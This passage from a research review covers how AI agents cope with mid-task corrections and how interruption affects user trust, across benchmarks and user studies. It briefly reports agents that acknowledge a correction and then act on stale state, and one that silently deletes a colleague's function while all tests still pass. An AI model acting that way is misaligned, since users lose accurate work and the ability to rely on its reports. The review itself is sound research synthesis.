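In most runs, the researchers put the update inside the ongoing reasoning. In others, they closed the reasoning and sent the update as a new user message, which is closer to how coding agents deliver corrections. Updates inside the reasoning worked slightly better, with the largest difference for Magistral on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only those updates had the reassuring text around them. Without that text, they worked worse than user messages, so the wording seems to matter more than the position.

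Qwen3 and Magistral also had trouble with the format after a new user message. Qwen3 supports only one reasoning section per reply and often failed to open and close a second one correctly. The researchers accepted any correct result regardless of format, but both models' overall accuracy was still relatively low.

### How far the results reach

Most of the models are small, and all the open ones date from 2025. Additional tests on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano showed similar patterns. Each run contained one clear interruption at a point chosen in advance, whereas real users may send several vague ones. No run involved tools, though *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests interruptions of agents that operate websites.

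Closed models are harder to study because their providers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning. Wu and colleagues approximated the test on GPT-5.4-Mini by switching off its internal reasoning and asking it to write out its steps in a labelled part of the answer. All three failures appeared, but this setup made the model much weaker than normal, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a test of its real reasoning.

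Other work suggests that the way a program inserts an update can prevent much of the loss. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) built a system that needs no training and lets a model reason and write its reply at the same time. When new information arrives, the system adds it to the original prompt, the reasoning and the reply at once. On MATH-500 problems split into two parts, accuracy was close to the level reached with the full problem from the start if the second part arrived early, but fell if it arrived later. Placing the update in the prompt may give the model less reason to doubt it.

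Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, extended the test to newer Qwen models and to pictures. They gave a model an image with an error that made the question impossible to answer correctly, then replaced it with the correct image while the model was reasoning. The models could use the new image, but accuracy again fell when the change came later, and somewhat faster than for text. This was partly because picture questions needed less reasoning, so a late correction sometimes arrived after the model had answered.

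### Training models to accept interruptions

Wu and colleagues leave training to others but suggest simulating interruptions, rewarding correct answers, and penalising leakage, panic and self-doubt. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) tried something close to this with Qwen3-8B, for agents that hold spoken conversations. When new input arrives, such as more of the user's sentence or a tool call's result, their program closes the model's reasoning, adds the input as a new message and lets the model resume.

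The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The reward depended on results that a program could check. The share of tasks completed as speech streamed in rose from 48% to 73%. Most of those tasks give the model a single request piece by piece, so they test whether it can use new information as it arrives more than whether it can handle a user who changes their mind.

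The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Li and Shi first used another language model as the judge, and it rated the models' conversations higher when the models reasoned throughout. A second judge rated the reasoned conversations lower for all seven models tested. Models trained on the first judge's scores also met fewer requirements on an objective checklist when they reasoned. In a later round, favoring brevity in every case made the model worse at chaining several tool calls.

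The penalties that Wu and colleagues propose could have similar side effects. Penalizing long answers after a stop might teach a model to give up too soon, which is the panic that another penalty is meant to prevent. If every update in training is genuine, penalizing doubt would teach the model to accept any text presented as coming from the user, so training would need false updates too.

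## Experiments on agents redirected partway through a task

When an agent is corrected while working on a website, it has to revise its reasoning and also account for the changes its earlier clicks and typing made to the page. *When Users Change Their Mind*, by Zou, Miao and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for this situation, InterruptBench, in April 2026. It sends an agent a new instruction partway through a web task and measures whether the agent completes the corrected request and how many actions it takes.

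### How InterruptBench works

Zou and colleagues started from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks that people had already checked. The tasks run on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a street map. To determine whether the agent succeeded, a program checks its answer, the web address where it finished, or the resulting state of the site.

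Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rewrote each task as a flawed first request and a message that repairs it. It did this in three ways:

- In an *addition*, the first request lacks a detail that the message supplies.
- In a *revision*, the first request contains a wrong detail that the message corrects.
- In a *retraction*, the first request contains an extra condition that the message drops.

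The request and the message together had to mean the same as the original task, and the right answer was supposed to depend on the message. The researchers reviewed every rewritten task by hand.

In each test, the agent first works through the flawed request to the end while the program counts its actions. The program then replays those actions up to a chosen point, by default 60% of the way through, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrives after the ninth.

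The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and a Qwen3 model. It isn't clear which Qwen3 model was used, because it is listed with 480 billion parameters in the description of the experiment and 235 billion in the results.

### Most recoveries come within ten actions

The main measure is a success curve, $SR(k)$, which gives the share of episodes in which the agent completes the corrected task within $k$ actions of the message:

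$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to finish episode $i$. The term in the sum is 1 if the agent finished within $k$ actions and 0 if it didn't.

In an invented example with five episodes, four agents finish the corrected task after 3, 6, 8 and 14 actions, and the fifth never does. $SR(5)$ is 20%, because one of the five agents finishes within 5 actions. $SR(10)$ is 60% and $SR(20)$ is 80%. The curve then stays at 80% because the fifth agent never finishes.

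For all six models, the share of tasks completed rose quickly until about the tenth action and then levelled off. On additions, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty. After thirty actions, Sonnet 4.5 had completed 44%, Haiku 4.5 38%, DeepSeek 30%, Qwen 26% and Mistral 23%.

The early plateau partly reflects how short the tasks are. Runs in the additions test averaged 10 to 15 actions, so an agent that was going to succeed usually had little left to do. The curve also can't show when an agent first acted on the message. An agent that complies at once and needs nine actions to finish looks the same as one that ignores the message for six actions and finishes in the next three.

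The failures may matter more to users than the speed. Even the best model failed almost half the tasks after receiving all the information it needed, and allowing it more actions made little difference.

### What the comparison leaves out

Zou and colleagues compare each interrupted run with one in which the agent never receives the message but the program still judges it against the corrected request. The paper's counts of successes and failures give the final success rates for both:

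| Model | Additions: without → with the message | Revisions: without → with | Retractions: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

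(For revisions and retractions, the paper's captions swap the labels for "only the interrupted run succeeded" and "only the other run succeeded". The percentages here use the reading that agrees with its success curves.)

Agents that never received a revision rarely succeeded, since they were working from a wrong detail. Agents that never received a retraction did better than those, probably because an agent can respect an unnecessary condition and still reach the right answer.

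The results show that agents use the messages that interrupt them. But the paper reports no run in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start, so the results don't show how much the interruption itself lowered the completion rate. If Opus 4.5 would have completed 55% of the tasks with the full request, the interruption made no difference, but if it would have completed 75%, the interruption lowered its rate by 20 percentage points.

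### Interruptions that break a task

An interruption can also make an agent fail when it would otherwise have reached the right answer. On additions, Opus 4.5 failed 1 of the 22 tasks it had completed without the interruption, and Mistral failed 5 of 14. Across all six models, the total was 20 of 105.

Those counts are too small to rank the models. The retraction test had more cases, and Opus 4.5 lost 6 of 50 successes, Mistral lost 10 of 21, and the total was 45 of 203. In both tests, about a fifth of the successes were lost after a message that should have made the task clearer.

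Some of them might have disappeared anyway, because the paired runs match only up to the interruption and a model can choose differently on a second attempt by chance. If every message had been necessary, the 105 successes would not have occurred, so in those cases either the agent guessed well or the first request was good enough.

Haiku 4.5 used 6.67 more actions and 1,808 more tokens in the three tasks where the interruption made it fail. The paper mistakenly cites these numbers as evidence that weaker models work harder to recover. In the 52 tasks that Haiku completed only with the message, it used 2.31 fewer actions and about 331 more tokens than without the message. Five of the six models used fewer actions in such tasks, and Mistral used about half an action more.

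Averaged over all the additions, the message changed the number of actions by less than one for every model. Token output rose by between 38 for Qwen and 1,699 for Haiku, so the correction mostly made the agents write more. On retractions, all six models took fewer actions with the message, and Opus 4.5 took about eight fewer. An agent can waste many steps looking for something that meets an unnecessary condition before it gives up.

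### The old starting point on the map

In one failure that Zou and colleagues describe, a user asks how walking and driving times compare for a trip to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start from a place called Randyland.

In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so the route on the page doesn't change. It then reads the two times and reports the difference for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate the route before it answers.

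This is the simplest form of stale state. The program delivered the message, and the model didn't reject it out of doubt, as the reasoning models tested by Wu and colleagues often did. But the correction isn't absorbed until the form matches it. The rollback rule from *Revisable by Design* wouldn't catch the error, because its scan skips reversible actions such as filling in a field.

The benchmark paper describes its interruptions as adding information without invalidating earlier progress. That description doesn't fit this case, because the message made the calculated route useless. The paper also doesn't report how many of the failures had this cause, so the example shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

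A person watching the agent could have caught the mistake by looking at the form, whereas the agent's reply alone might have seemed fine.

### Several interruptions in one task

In a harder test, the first request had up to three flaws, mixing missing details, errors and extra conditions. The agent then received up to three messages, each of which repaired one flaw. These are the success rates, in percent:

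| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |

Every message supplies information the agent needs, so a higher score after three messages than after one mainly reflects a more complete request and doesn't show that agents benefit from interruptions. The same information might have helped more if the agent had received it at the start.

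Zou and colleagues treat DeepSeek's drop from 21.2% to 20.6% at the third message as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to one task out of 165.

This test and the earlier ones all lead to the same 165 final requests, so comparing them gives a better indication of harm. Opus 4.5 completed 52–55% of the tasks when the full change came in one message, but 42% when it was spread over three. DeepSeek fell from 26–30% to 21%, and Mistral from 18–22% to 14%. Haiku and Sonnet each did about as well either way. The first requests were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that some models lose track when a correction arrives in pieces.

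### Early and late messages

In an appendix, the researchers varied the timing of the message, sending it 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through the original run. They conclude that large models do best when interrupted late, because they can reuse more finished work, while smaller models do worse with late interruptions because they have more outdated state to repair.

The data behind this contain errors. DeepSeek's results at the last three positions are identical to Haiku's on every website, and Mistral's at 80% are identical to Qwen's. Haiku's 28% at the 60% position also conflicts with the 37 to 38% it reached at that position in all three main tests. Most likely, someone pasted DeepSeek's numbers into Haiku's rows.

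Haiku showed the most striking decline, from 44% to 24%, and without it the pattern is weak. Only Opus 4.5 supports the claim about large models. It rose from 47% with the earliest message to 57% with the latest, while Sonnet 4.5, also a strong model, fell from 47% to 42%.

### The full request at once, or in pieces

Two benchmarks for coding agents include the comparison that InterruptBench lacks, with opposite results. Both test whether an agent can incorporate later instructions into work it has already done. The user speaks only after the agent has stopped, so neither strictly tests interruptions.

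*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one, the agent received the complete specification and worked alone. In the other, a second language model played a developer who started with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and revealed further requirements one at a time, in about seven messages per task. Both forms used the same final tests.

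Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks when given the full specification and 26.7% when given the requirements gradually. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its average cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. All five models did worse with gradual requirements, though Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 percentage points.

In an audit of 287 failed attempts, about a third of the labels were for plain programming mistakes, and about another third were for requirements that the agent had received earlier but left out of its final version. About 12% marked cases in which the simulated developer never mentioned a necessary requirement, so the benchmark itself caused some of the failures. The simulated developer's manner also affected scores. With a more neutral developer, who handed over requirements when asked, both Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 reached 29.3%, still far below their scores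 when they received all the requirements upfront.

By contrast, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, found that models completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages. They tested 12 models on 61 tasks, each of which extends an existing program in two to eight stages. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, the figures were 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%.

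Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the messages the agents receive. In the test by Feng and colleagues, each new request clearly describes a behaviour, and the program skips any that the agent has already built. Each message therefore identifies something missing, and the agent gets another full working session to add it. The simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* is vaguer, so the agent has to ask questions to learn the requirements. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before it had heard the rest.

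The agent often failed to make a full repair even when it received accurate failure reports. When a stage failed its checks, the agent got everything requested so far working within two corrections in only 15.4% of cases. A fifth of the successful repairs of a single requirement left another requirement unmet, and 11.4% of the features that had worked at one check failed at a later one.

### Newer models and changes in the middle of the work

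The models in InterruptBench all date from 2025. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems, including several of the strongest from 2026, on changes that arrive while the agent is still working.

An agent starts a task, and at a chosen point a program saves the agent's files, history and tools. The agent then continues twice from that saved state, once with nothing changed and once after a change that matters to the task. There are 120 scenarios, each with nine possible positions for the change.

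Success dropped for all 17 systems. The last column of this table gives the share of undisturbed successes that the system repeated after the change:

| System | Success without a change | Success after a change | Successes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
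| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

GPT-6 Astra completed far more tasks than Kimi K2.6 under both conditions, but it retained a slightly smaller share of its successes when something changed. Among these systems, agents that were better at programming were no more likely to retain their successes.

These drops are larger than what a user would lose by sending a correction, for three reasons. First, only three of the 12 kinds of change concern the request: a newly disclosed requirement, corrective feedback and a revised goal. The others include edits by colleagues, expired sessions and outdated test results. Second, the run with a change has to pass extra checks. For example, the agent must look at the current state before its first edit and again after its last one, and it fails if it doesn't, even when its code is right. Third, the changed task may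 be harder than the original, and no run gives the agent the changed task from the beginning for comparison.

Changes to the request were still difficult. When new requirements were disclosed, 13 of the 17 systems never completed the same task both with and without the change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 16.2%. Huang and colleagues examined 24 cases in detail using GPT-5.6 Sol, six of which involved a change to the request or a correction. The agent succeeded in three of those six without the change or correction and in none with it.

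In one of the 24 cases, a cancellation arrives after the agent has caused an effect outside its workspace. The agent carries out the compensating action successfully, according to the log, but the run fails because the agent didn't preserve part of the workspace. In another case, a colleague adds a function while the agent is fixing a bug. The agent uses the function, then later deletes it. All 39 original tests pass, so a user who relied on them wouldn't notice the deletion.

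Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra scored about 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions rather than the first three. Claude Fable 5.1 lost about 15 points and Claude Opus 5 about 12, while some weaker systems gained two or three. Zou and colleagues reported the opposite for large models on websites. One possible explanation is that an agent on a website is already close to the right page when a late message arrives, while a late change in a program can affect many edits that depend on each other. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

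Huang and colleagues then tested three aids on five of the systems, adding them cumulatively: a notice that something had changed, a fresh view of the current state, and removal of the conversation from before the change. Together, the aids raised the share of paired successes by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. Allowing more than four million tokens per run made almost no difference. The old context seems to limit agents more than a shortage of tokens does, though even with all three aids the systems succeeded in at most 17.5% of cases.

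A takeover creates a similar conflict when the person edits files the agent is using. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for this, inserts small edits that clash with the task, along with a message from the user. The edits average seven changed lines on one of its problem sets.

### Stopping an agent and resuming later

A user who stops an agent may restart it in a new session or hand the work to a different agent. The files and forms remain as the first agent left them, but the new agent has only the information the program passes to it.

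*ContinuityBench*, a 2026 framework, measures what is lost in such a restart. It takes an existing benchmark and runs each task once without interruption. It then stops the agent at controlled points and has it resume from the live state with one of three things: no information about the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full history of the actions. It uses the original benchmark's checks to determine whether the task succeeded.

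The experiments used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks covering customer service conversations, everyday apps and command-line work. Interruption lowered the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%. Because the request stayed the same, the loss comes from stopping and resuming. If the average includes runs that resumed with no information, the loss would be smaller for someone who redirects an agent in the same conversation.

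The summary alone did better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. This is weak evidence, because if the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 of 18 comparisons about a quarter of the time by chance. But the result agrees with the gain Huang and colleagues found from removing old dialogue, and with one of the failures identified in the traces, in which richer context steered the agent too strongly.

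Other work finds that passing on information about earlier work reduces effort more clearly than it improves success. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had three other models take over, with four levels of information about the earlier work. Models that received notes or a record of that work needed 20 to 59% fewer steps at the median, and 42 to 63% fewer input tokens, than those that saw only the files. The share of problems they solved changed less, and the change varied by model. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six receiving models on 1,039 tasks. A structured record helped all six find the relevant evidence in a code repository and helped most continue the work.

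Sometimes the user wants the agent to do something else first and then return to the original task. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this in agents that navigate physical spaces and must resume from wherever the extra task has taken them. *IHBench* (2026) studies a similar problem in voice agents that lead a caller through fixed steps, such as processing an insurance claim, and must recover after the caller interrupts.

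In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users interrupted five voice agents that were reporting results aloud. The agents resumed the report in 74% of cases when the user had asked them to pause, but in only 49% when the user had asked a question, although their instructions required them to resume in both cases. They also had trouble finding the right place to continue. The program sends audio faster than the user hears it, so an agent that assumes the user has heard everything it sent can skip the part that the user interrupted.

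## User studies: whether being able to correct an agent preserves trust

In most of the benchmarks, a program controls when the correction arrives and what it contains. A real user has to notice a problem, decide whether to step in, and then decide how much to let the agent do. In the experiment that gives the most direct evidence on trust, with 248 people, those who could correct the agent trusted it about as much as those who couldn't, and were no better at telling when it was wrong. Other studies show how people step in and what they gain from it, but measure satisfaction or ease of use instead of trust.

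### How often people step in, and why

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CowPilot*, a browser extension in which the agent shows each action before taking it. The agent goes ahead unless the person pauses it within five seconds. After pausing, the person can do some steps by hand and press "resume". The program adds those steps to the agent's history, so the model has a record of what the person changed.

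The researchers tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, the set of practice websites that InterruptBench also draws on. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, people stepped in 0.73 times per task and took 15.2% of the steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, they took almost half of the steps. The participants were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system and presumably watched it closely, so these figures may not hold for ordinary users.

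A year later, the same group recruited 20 people to use the tool. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had each person complete ten set tasks, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, and ten tasks of their own choice. These are the averages per task:

| | Set tasks | Own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by the agent | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Steps by the person | 1.6 | 0.9 |
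| Agent's time | 93.1 seconds | 71.7 seconds |
| Person's time | 23.9 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

People took about 18% of the steps on the set tasks and 13% on tasks of their own, close to the authors' share in the first study. The paper also reports totals of 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps over the 400 sessions. The agent total fits the averages, but the human total works out to 3.7 steps per session, about three times what the averages imply. The averages look more reliable, because the data used to train a prediction model has only about one intervention step for every seven other steps, even though it excludes people who never intervened.

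Participants stepped in for three kinds of reasons. The first was to correct a mistake or free an agent that kept repeating the same useless action. The second was to state a preference, which they had often left out of the request. For example, people thought to specify a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. The third was to help with things the agent couldn't handle, such as complicated menus and CAPTCHAs. This group also includes stopping the agent before it had done anything wrong, which people did particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of its errors. This pattern is the clearest sign in the study that past failures changed how people behaved.

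In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of reasons for taking over from an agent when 12 people spent an hour with Microsoft's research prototype of the same name. Each participant ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. Eight people took over because the agent was slow, seven because they thought it had made an error, and three because they wanted to make a choice themselves. Many of these takeovers were therefore not signs of distrust.

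What people do after stepping in may be more informative. Huq and colleagues sorted their 20 users into four styles with a clustering algorithm. Hands-off users let the agent run. Hands-on users stepped in often and took turns with it. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Collaborative users stepped in earlier and consistently handed control back. The researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to establish that the same groups exist elsewhere. But the last two styles show why counting interruptions isn't enough, since two people who each interrupt an agent once may differ in whether they hand control back.

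### Whether the results improve

In the CowPilot test, people and agents together did better than either alone, provided that the agent was reasonably good:

| Who did the task | Success | Steps by the person | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agent alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o agent with a person | 95% | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama agent alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Llama agent with a person | 81% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
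| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

About one human step per task was enough to double the GPT-4o agent's success rate. The six-percentage-point advantage over a person working alone is less certain, since it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the Llama agent, the person did less than half the usual clicking and typing but did worse than when working alone.

An earlier and much larger study, *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), did find a benefit. In 150 recorded sessions, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with a GPT-4o agent in a shared workspace where both could write. Users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo work in 86% of the travel-planning sessions, 74% of the data-analysis sessions, and 66% of the sessions on writing a research paper's literature review.

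Part of that advantage comes from extra information. As in InterruptBench, the agent working alone had only the opening request, while people in the joint sessions could add whatever they had left out. Shao and colleagues still found communication failures in 65% of the joint sessions, such as agents that didn't report their progress, and failures of situational awareness in 40%, such as agents that ignored earlier feedback.

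In the Magentic-UI paper, help from a simulated user raised the system's accuracy on a set of research questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user was a second language model with access to side information, including a human-written plan for each question. Ten of the 12 human participants tried to change a plan while the agent was working, and the agent adapted only some of the time. One participant said that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

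### Whether trust follows accuracy

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used an online experiment to test how control over an agent affects users' trust in it. The agent, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, first wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could only accept what the agent did, one could edit the plan, one could correct each step as the agent carried it out, and one could do both.

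The agent stopped at every step for the people who could correct it, and they could approve its action, tell it what was wrong, or specify the right action. This is closer to a coding agent's approval prompts than to an interruption.

Of the 124 people who could correct individual steps, 114 did so at least once. They specified the action themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times.

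Their involvement helped on some tasks and did harm on others. The table shows how often the final result was correct:

| Task | Agent alone | Person edits the plan | Person corrects steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair appointment | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
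| Return flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency task shows that people who can correct an agent may still be unable to fix its error. The agent's plan put both trades into one step, but the software could turn each step into only one action, so the agent skipped a trade. People who could edit the plan could split the step in two, but those who could only correct the actions could not add the missing trade, and none of them got a correct result.

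In the Japan trip task, the agent's plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting the steps helped, although more than three-quarters of the people who could do this still ended up with a wrong result. In the alarm task, the agent's plan was already perfect, and people who edited it made it worse.

After each plan and each result, He and colleagues asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted it to be correct. An answer counted as *calibrated* if the participant trusted something correct or distrusted something flawed. Each participant's score is the share of their answers that were calibrated.

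Three of the six original plans were flawless, so a person who trusted all six would have scored 0.50. Participants who couldn't edit the plans scored 0.51 and 0.50 in their two groups, and those who could scored 0.50 in both. When the plan was flawed and people couldn't edit it, 79 to 97% trusted it anyway, depending on the task and group. The researchers suspect that the plans' neat, logical layout made them look right.

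People were somewhat better at judging the finished work. The four groups scored between 0.64 and 0.66, while someone who trusted every result would have scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so seeing the outcome evidently helped. Being able to correct the agent along the way didn't help further, as people with and without that option scored almost the same. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results.

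Control also made no significant difference to *stated trust* in the questionnaire at the end of the session. But it made people less confident in the plans and actions they had been involved in, and it made the work more demanding. Editing plans, for example, increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people considered risky, which makes it impossible to tell whether the flaws or the stakes caused the poor judgements. The stakes were also imaginary, since participants earned a five-pence bonus for a correct result and lost no real money when the agent forgot a currency trade.

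### Why people may want control anyway

Research on forecasting suggests that people value control even when they have very little of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) addresses the tendency to stop using an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even though it forecasts better than people do. In three studies with incentives for the task, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when they could make only very small changes.

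This is good evidence that some control makes people more willing to use an imperfect system, but it doesn't show that the same is true of agents, or that using them more would be good. People in the forecasting studies gained by using the algorithm more because it forecast better than they did. In the CowPilot test, the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 48% of tasks and people on 89%, so a user who relied on the agent more without watching it would usually have done worse.

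Correcting an agent also differs from correcting a forecast because the correction may fail or come too late. If a person lowers a forecast by five points, the change takes effect as entered. An agent can acknowledge a new starting point for a journey and still leave the old one in the form, as happened in InterruptBench. It may also buy the ticket while the person is still thinking about what to change, whereas a forecast stays the same until the person adjusts it.

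One experiment on agents did isolate the effect of free interruption. Shao and colleagues compared their normal system, which lets the person write or act at any moment, with a version that locked the person out during the agent's turn. Professional travel planners and data analysts made 20 comparisons for each kind of task. Average satisfaction on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.95 with free interruption and 3.55 without it for travel plans, and 4.25 with it and 3.55 without it for data analysis. People preferred free interruption 70% of the time.

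Letting people interrupt freely hardly changed the quality of the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality on travel tasks was 0.84 with free interruption and 0.81 without it. On data analysis, it was 0.81 with and 0.79 without. Free interruption did make people happier with the process, but some of that difference may come from waiting, because the version without it also forced the person and the agent to take turns.

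People don't always want more opportunities to step in. Half of the Magentic-UI participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments. In a follow-up to their study of 20 users, Huq and colleagues changed the agent to ask for help only when a model predicted that the person would want to step in. Ratings were 36.8% higher on average across six questions, including one about the sense of control.

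That increase is hard to interpret. Only four of the original 20 users returned, and the other 12 raters had never used the older version. The better of the two models trained to predict when a person would step in was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting that the person won't. If the ratings reflect a real improvement, it may have come from asking people less often, regardless of when they were asked.

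### Trust after repeated failures

A single hour with an agent is too short to show what happens when it keeps failing, and the nearest evidence concerns robots. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot co-worker to win back trust after each of several mistakes. The experiment had 240 participants, according to Kowatek's blog post about it, *Trust in robots by humans can have its limits*. In a University of Michigan announcement, the researchers said that none of these strategies ever fully repaired trust over three mistakes and three attempts at repair.

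In *Robot*, an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, Robert also says he expects some people to work around a robot that has let them down, so the robot gets no chance to show that it has improved. The people in the web study who stopped an agent in advance, on tasks it had already got wrong, may have been doing something similar.

But an apology is a weak substitute for a correction. When a person redirects a software agent, its next few actions show whether the message worked. A correction that works could restore trust faster than any apology, but one that the agent agrees to and then ignores could destroy it faster. Users can also limit the damage without giving up on the agent. Someone whose agent has booked the wrong hotel three times can still let it search for hotels but require approval for every payment, a distinction that a single trust score would miss.

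### How long people take to notice an error

Control is useful only if the person notices the agent's error in time, and none of the five agent studies reports how long people take to notice one. CowPilot's preview gives a person at most five seconds to prevent an action, but the paper doesn't report how often people failed to do so in time. Its successor recorded the time of every action and a snapshot of each page across 400 sessions. Marking the agent's mistakes in those records would show how long people took to step in after each one.

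People don't act on every error they notice, so an error that someone noticed but let pass would look unnoticed in a log. In the Magentic-UI study, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Another realised that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, then said "I'm just gonna trust it."

People who run several tasks at once will presumably notice errors later. Many of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to work this way, and one said that watching the system the whole time would defeat the purpose. Four asked for a way to return to a finished step and rerun the task from there, especially to fix errors made while they weren't looking.

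A missing action is harder to notice than a wrong detail, such as a date, that appears on the screen. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan left out a currency trade, and people had to compare the plan with the original request to catch the omission.

### Deserved trust or comfort

If people do keep using an agent longer when they can correct it, they may be right to. A GPT-4o agent that fails half its tasks alone and almost none with a little help deserves more trust when someone can help it. People who abandoned such an agent after its first mistake would lose a useful tool, just as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies lost accuracy when they rejected a better forecaster.

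The other reading is that control mainly makes people comfortable. The forecasting studies support this, since a person who can barely change a forecast can't correct a seriously wrong one. So does the participant who left the aquarium prices uncorrected. That participant had said they felt confident leaving several tasks running because the system seemed to have many safeguards. But an action guard that requires approval before a payment doesn't stop the agent from using a price from the wrong website.

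In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who had control were no better at spotting flawed plans, and they were less confident. These results don't fit well with the idea that control improves judgement or the idea that it simply makes people comfortable. Perhaps having the option to step in comforts people, while having to check every step reminds them of what could go wrong. That would also explain why people liked free interruption in *Collaborative Gym* but disliked approving small actions in Magentic-UI. No study has given the same people both arrangements and measured their trust.

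So far, the case for letting people correct agents rests more on better results than on people getting better at judging the agent's work. Stepping in can improve the work even if the person remains poor at recognising errors, because some errors are obvious and some corrections supply missing information. But people who trust an agent because they can stop it may not check its work closely enough to catch errors that look plausible.

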